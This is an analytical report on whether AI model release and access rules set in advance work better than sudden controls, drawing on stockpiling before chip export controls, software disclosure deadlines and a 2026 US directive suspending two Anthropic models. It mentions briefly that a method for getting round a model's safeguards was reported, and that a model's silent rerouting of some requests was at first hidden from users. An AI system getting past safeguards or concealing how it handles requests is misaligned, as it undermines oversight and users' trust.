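Suppliers did not always honour the treaty's promise of access. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly prevented sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stricter safeguards. The treaty's record therefore reflects these case-by-case refusals as well as the original exchange.

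### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

A report of a software flaw is dual-use information because it can help the software's maker fix the flaw or help an attacker exploit it. Under a disclosure deadline, a rule everyone knows before the flaw is found, the researcher tells the maker first and publishes the details after a fixed period.

Disclosure deadlines are meant to push companies to fix software flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied flaws from the early 2000s and estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers released patches sooner than others.

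The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the same team's data and questioned the common belief that public disclosure leads to faster patches. Unlike the statistical model, the plot doesn't adjust for differences between flaws or companies. If researchers are more likely to publish flaws that companies are slow to fix, for instance, an unadjusted comparison would make disclosure look ineffective. But the model can adjust only for differences that the team measured.

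Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* that disclosure increased attacks, though attacks became less frequent over time. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. It found that publishing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies act more urgently. A deadline avoids much of this harm if the company finishes the patch before the deadline.

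The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, gives software makers to fix a flaw. If a company releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Project Zero says that when Google's researchers previously let companies choose the date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

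The team's records cover 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it began offering a 14-day extension, and July 2025:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Companies seem to work towards the deadline. Of the 298 flaws still unfixed after 90 days, 238 were fixed within the next two weeks. But the team grants the two-week extension only to companies that promise a fix in that time, so these were the cases closest to completion. The team also reports that one company responded 40 per cent faster over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and companies may have become faster for other reasons, but the results differ greatly from its earlier experience.

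Google Project Zero generally refuses to share unpublished reports with other affected organisations, because it has found that sharing them increases the risk of leaks and slows repairs. But because of this secrecy, a company that builds another company's software into its products may learn of a flaw too late. In July 2025 the team began announcing within about a week which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). It was still applying 90-day deadlines to new reports in November 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025).

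Other researchers have also settled on 90 days as a baseline, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The rule depends on developers having time to fix flaws, and AI now finds them much faster. By July 2026, Project Glasswing had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). If a volunteer can fix 10 flaws in 90 days and receives 40 reports, 30 flaws would become public without a patch under a strict deadline. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an article calling for large-scale patch coordination and investment in automated repair.

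### What the better results have in common

| Regime | Is there a substitute? | Do the same dates apply to everyone? | How do breaches come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, but old equipment needs conversion | No, the end dates were 14 years apart | Air measurements and customs checks |
| HFCs in the EU | Yes, but it often needs new equipment | No, the EU began four years early | Mostly customs seizures and investigations |
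| Nuclear technology | For electricity, but not for a weapon | No, five states may keep weapons | Inspections and intelligence |
| Software flaws | Yes, the patched software | Mostly, though some users install patches late | Often only when someone attacks |

Substitutes probably did the most to make the CFC phase-out work, because most users wanted a cold refrigerator and didn't care which gas was inside. But a substitute that requires expensive new equipment, as with HFCs, does little to reduce demand in the year supply is cut. In the nuclear case, lawful supply can satisfy only governments with peaceful aims, because a government that wants a weapon will not accept a power station instead.

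Setting different deadlines for different countries contributed to the smuggling of both CFCs and HFCs. A shared deadline would have removed much of the price gap, but developing countries might have refused to join without extra time. Some CFC smuggling may therefore have been a consequence of getting more countries to join. Governments could have reduced it by requiring licences and limiting exports before the first deadline, instead of adding licences after smugglers had established their routes.

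Licences work best when officials can track goods after they cross the border, as the gap in Europe's HFC rules shows. Independent detection also helps, because air measurements can reveal CFC-11 once it is released, even if a smuggler falsified the licence. Nuclear inspectors have this advantage to a lesser degree at sites they know about.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of agreeing early. The Montreal Protocol combined published dates with funding, trade restrictions and new chemicals, so no one can tell what the dates would have achieved alone. Governments may also find it easier to agree early when an industry already expects to have a substitute. For the nuclear treaty, there is no comparison group of similar countries under a late agreement, and software companies differ in many ways besides the deadlines they face.

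The regimes also differ in how early they set their rules. Companies had sold CFCs for more than half a century before governments agreed to phase them out, and five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Both agreements came before most of the restrictions took effect but long after the technology existed. Only the disclosure deadlines were set before anyone had found the flaws they cover, and they apply to information that researchers intend to publish anyway.

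The global HFC phase-down may provide a better test. Most developing countries must make their first cut by 2029, while another group only freezes its use in 2028 and cuts later. Researchers could compare prices and suspicious trade in the two groups before and after each date. The comparison would be especially useful if some governments introduced tracking earlier than others. Researchers would need to account for differences in wealth, climate and enforcement.

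## AI release and access rules set in advance

Since none of the earlier regimes isolates the effect of agreeing early, the case for early AI rules rests largely on reasoning. It has four premises:

1. A sudden cut-off leaves people who depend on a technology looking for another way to get it.
2. If there is a known lawful route, most ordinary buyers will take it and illicit sellers will lose customers.
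3. If all the main suppliers apply the same rules, a buyer whom one supplier refuses cannot simply go to the next.
4. A developer that knows the rules for a future model can secure its weights and set up identity checks before there is anything to steal.

If all four hold, a rule announced early should cause less illicit diffusion than the same rule imposed without warning. But advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile, and giving vetted users lawful access increases the number of people who could leak. Suppliers outside an agreement can ignore it. A rule written before a model exists must define which models it covers, often with a fixed threshold that goes out of date. Of these problems, only stockpiling has much data behind it.

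### Stockpiling before a control

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware controls, argues that Chinese companies stockpile whenever they expect a restriction to take effect. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, are one example. In December 2023, the month before new Dutch restrictions began, China imported $1.1 billion of them from the Netherlands, almost 1,000 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The machines are so expensive that a few deliveries can greatly change a monthly total.

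The evidence from Japan is more mixed. In June 2023, the month before Japanese controls began, China's imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment rose 41.6 per cent from May but were 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries over June and July were about 70 per cent higher than in the same months of 2022 (Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*).

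Buying was also heavy over longer periods. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* reports that imports in the first seven months of 2024 rose by 44 per cent to $25.9 billion, as Chinese companies prepared for wider sanctions. But 2023 was a weak year, and the increase over 2022 was only 20 per cent. China was also building its own chip industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* estimates that three rounds of one state fund totalled about $100 billion, so some of this equipment was probably for factories China would have built anyway.

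Stockpiling is easier to identify when the notice period is short. In December 2024 the United States announced limits on selling China high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The limits took effect about a month later. In that month Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million units, more than half of a Chinese stockpile of 13 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The full stockpile would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts the value of that month's shipments at more than $1 billion.

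A few months later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025 (KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*). Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter (The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*), compared with average sales of about $4.27 billion a quarter in the previous year (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*). If Nvidia had filled every order, Chinese buyers would have gained about eight months of extra supply.

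Nvidia did not fill all the rush orders, because the US government imposed the H20 licence requirement in April, when the company had shipped only several billion dollars' worth. Because the requirement came as a surprise, buyers could stockpile fewer chips. Not all the rush orders were for stockpiling, since the popularity of DeepSeek's models had also raised demand for chips.

Late rules don't avoid the problem, however. After several rounds of tightening, Chinese companies expected more and bought ahead without official notice. Differences in when governments acted also gave them time to buy. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan's controls began nine months later, and a set of Dutch restrictions followed in January 2024. The House committee found that toolmakers outside the United States greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as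 Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers. The committee wants stricter allied controls, but its figures come from the toolmakers themselves and support the premise that matching rules close gaps.

Governments could reduce stockpiling by starting controls on the day they announce them, or by capping sales at normal levels during the notice period. The risk depends on the technology. Buyers can stockpile chips but not access to a hosted model. A developer could still rush to collect the model's answers for distillation. Notice is most dangerous for open weights, because everyone who wants a copy can download one before the deadline.

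### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. For advanced chips, the rule exempted 18 allies from most licence requirements and set quotas for most other countries, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none of these chips. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies generally had four months, until 15 May, to comply, according to JD Supra.

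It was also the first US rule to control the export of model weights. It initially covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, and exempted open-weight models (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). A threshold like this is easy to apply but soon becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, while ordinary commercial models come to exceed the limit. A rule could instead exempt any model weaker than the best open-weight one, so that the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved, but officials would then need a reliable way to compare models.

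Countries outside the favoured 18, including some US allies, objected to the quotas. In May 2025, before the main obligations began, the Trump administration abandoned the rule without replacing it, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until its formal withdrawal in November 2026.

The Diffusion Rule therefore gave buyers a warning but never restricted them. Tom's Hardware linked the rush for H20s to the rule's approaching deadline, so the rule may have caused stockpiling without any later reduction in supply to offset it. It provides no evidence on whether advance notice reduces smuggling, because the controls never came into force. Its reversal does expose a weakness in the case for early rules, because companies will invest in compliance only if they expect a rule to last, and they now have less reason to prepare for the next one.

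### The June 2026 directive

The US Commerce Department gave no notice before issuing the directive that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive came on 12 June 2026 in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it instead of on a whole industry.

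Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon had alerted White House officials to a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow method, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

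The directive's legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July, a day after announcing that the government had relaxed the controls. The suspension lasted 19 days.

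The episode supports the premise about preparation. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks and kept the models running for Americans instead of shutting them down for everyone. It might also have decided that checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of users was not worth the effort.

### Where the users went

In the best available study, most developers moved to another Anthropic model when Fable 5 was suspended. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 people who had used Fable 5 before the suspension. Anthropic's coding tool can label the pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) it helps create, and many of these are public. While Fable 5 was first available, 82.3 per cent of the group's labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9 per cent named Fable 5 and 74.6 per cent named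 Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still on offer.

These developers did not slow down during the suspension. Including unlabelled work, they each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release and 5.2 after its return. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, and estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 4.3). Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had accepted 95 per cent of the work themselves.

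The labels don't show how many people moved to a rival's model, but the results suggest that a good legal substitute can meet most of the demand after a cut-off. This is probably less true for users who need a restricted model's special abilities, such as security researchers. It doesn't apply to developers in China, where Anthropic offers no legal substitute.

After Fable's return, only 26.9 per cent of the group's labelled pull requests named it again. This may reflect limits on its use rather than a loss of interest. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, Fable came back with a weekly usage cap and automatically sent coding requests to Opus 4.8.

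OpenRouter's figures show some movement to a Chinese competitor. Anthropic's share of weekly traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent at the end of June, while the share of GLM models, made by Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, within days of the directive. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable, so it would probably have attracted users even without the directive. GLM's gain was also more than twice Anthropic's loss, so many of its users must have come from elsewhere.

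Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe Z.ai's release as a response to the directive and argue that denying access drives customers to Chinese open models. Z.ai advertised its model as one that nobody could withdraw, but it could hardly have built GLM-5.2 in the few days between the directive and the release, so the directive can only have affected the timing and the advertising. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter.

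This is evidence of displacement, not of a black market. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone, so resellers had no working accounts to sell it through. A directive that cut off only foreigners might have produced a large illicit trade through American accounts.

The displacement still limits what matching rules among American companies could achieve. Within two weeks of the directive, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). At that point, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were both restricted, while anyone could download GLM-5.2.

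### Access in tiers

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Anthropic's release of one underlying model under two names on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A hospital laboratory or a security company therefore knows in advance that it can seek access lawfully and roughly who qualifies.

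The safeguards on the first Fable show how such a split can work. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic at first hid this switch from users for distillation requests, then apologised and made it visible two days after the release.

Because both tiers run on the same model, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach some of the abilities reserved for Mythos without going through a vetted user. This was the government's stated worry in June. Anthropic said at the time that no tester had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but that someone probably would eventually. A developer could avoid this risk by training the public model separately, but that would cost much more.

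OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 was less predictable. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step towards wider release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the government choosing who should have access, but the company complied. Organisations that were not on the list had no published standard they could meet to gain access.

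The main evidence of leakage from such programmes is still the Mythos Preview incident, in which outsiders gained access through an evaluation contractor. Mythos 5.2 is less than a month old, so the lack of reported leaks means little. The evidence that the programmes exclude defenders is stronger. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, the government had approved it only for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Institutions in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea had used an earlier version, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI.

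Commey offers a way to judge whether an early period for vetted defenders is worth having. It gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the public release comes after a time τ. The chance of a head start is then

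*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This example uses Commey's assumed λ of 0.95 a year, an invented average deployment time of six months (μ = 2) and a six-month wait before public release. Defenders then have a 52 per cent chance of deploying the model in time. Doubling the wait to a year raises the chance to 64 per cent. Keeping the six-month wait and halving the average deployment time instead raises it to 74 per cent, so helping defenders use the model quickly can be more effective than giving them longer.

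Commey leaves out leaks from the vetted users. A simple way to include them is to add their rate to λ. With 0.25 leaks to adversaries a year, or about a 22 per cent chance of at least one in any year, the first result would fall only from 52 to 50 per cent. On these assumptions, vetted users add little risk because adversaries already have other routes. The risk would be much greater if the users held copies of the weights.

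### The Stimson Center's criticism

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that restricting access to models like Mythos does more harm than good in the long run. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so any restriction will soon lose its effect. Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. A government can use them to punish a company it dislikes, and the directive came soon after a public dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

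The Stimson Center's main complaint is that restricting models takes money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while it was tightening control over AI. The Stimson Center is right that a delay helps little if nobody fixes the flaws. But it offers no evidence that the restrictions caused the proposed cut, and a government can both restrict models and fund repairs. If open models will catch up in six to nine months, withholding a model gives defenders that long to prepare. Better computer security does nothing to prevent the misuse of a model for biology. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos.

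### Restricting a discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide who should see the weaknesses in cryptography that their models had found. The companies had told the US government about them. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

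In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Even without a leak, another team with a similar model could find the same weakness, so secrecy protects the public only until that happens.

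That time is still valuable if engineers use it to replace the weak methods. They may need a lot of it, since some software still accepted export-grade encryption fifteen years after the United States dropped its limits. A 90-day deadline, which suits ordinary software flaws, could be far too short. Rules agreed before a company or an agency has a particular secret to protect could settle who hears of a weakness first and how long they have.

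### Access rules and pacing rules

Several proposals would settle part of this in advance, but some of them restrict development and not access.

IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a US government coordinator who would receive reports of dangerous abilities in AI models from developers and outside researchers, then alert the agencies and companies able to respond. This would suit a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses, because defenders would know who would warn them. But the proposal doesn't cover who may use the model afterwards.

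Verified downloads would limit access to a model's weights to people who had proved their identity. Meta used an early version of this rule for LLaMA, giving the weights only to approved researchers, but they leaked within about a week. The main difficulty is the number of holders. At the yearly risk of 1 per cent per holder assumed earlier, 500 holders would almost certainly produce at least one leak within a year. A hidden mark in each copy could at best help the developer identify who leaked it.

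Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait alone wouldn't protect the stronger model from theft, because its weights would already exist.

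Later that month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. His objection is the same one raised against fixed thresholds, although Altman and Brockman expect their limits to change over time.

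| Proposal | Main requirement | Does it decide who gets access? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Reports of dangerous abilities go to a coordinator | No, it shares warnings |
| Verified downloads | Users prove their identity before downloading weights | Yes |
| Amodei's plan | Testing, powers to block training and a wait between models | No, it mainly paces development |
| Altman and Brockman's plan | Safeguards before AI passes each agreed limit | No, it paces development |

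Pacing can still indirectly affect the illicit spread of models. A slower schedule gives companies more time to improve their security before they have a more dangerous model to protect, but it gives rivals who have not signed up more time to catch up. Neither plan specifies which customers should get the finished model.

### How to test early rules against late ones

No published study appears to compare the same AI access rule with and without advance notice. Hua compares developers with and without access to Fable, and Commey compares release policies using assumed rates. Comparing past export controls by length of notice would be misleading, because governments may give longer notice for goods that worry them less.

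An AI company could run a fairer test the next time it extends identity checks to new countries. It could pair countries with similar levels of use and resale, then randomly choose one from each pair to receive 90 days' notice. The checks would start on the same day everywhere, with the same lawful way to get an exception, so that only the notice differed. Researchers would track lawful use, the price of resold access and the number of local connections to known relays. They would also survey developers about how they reach the model. Because resellers work across borders, the researchers would need to count customers by where they live, not where their accounts are registered.

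For chips, a study would have to count purchases made before the control as well as after it. Suppose a country normally buys 100 chips a month. With a month's notice, it buys 300 in the last month and then smuggles in 20 a month. With no notice, it buys 100 in the last month and then smuggles in 30 a month, because more buyers have been caught unprepared. After a year, the country has more chips with notice (540) than without it (460). The totals are equal after 20 months, and from then on it has fewer chips with notice. A study that ended after one year would miss this reversal, and one that ignored the stockpile would wrongly find that notice reduced the total from the start.
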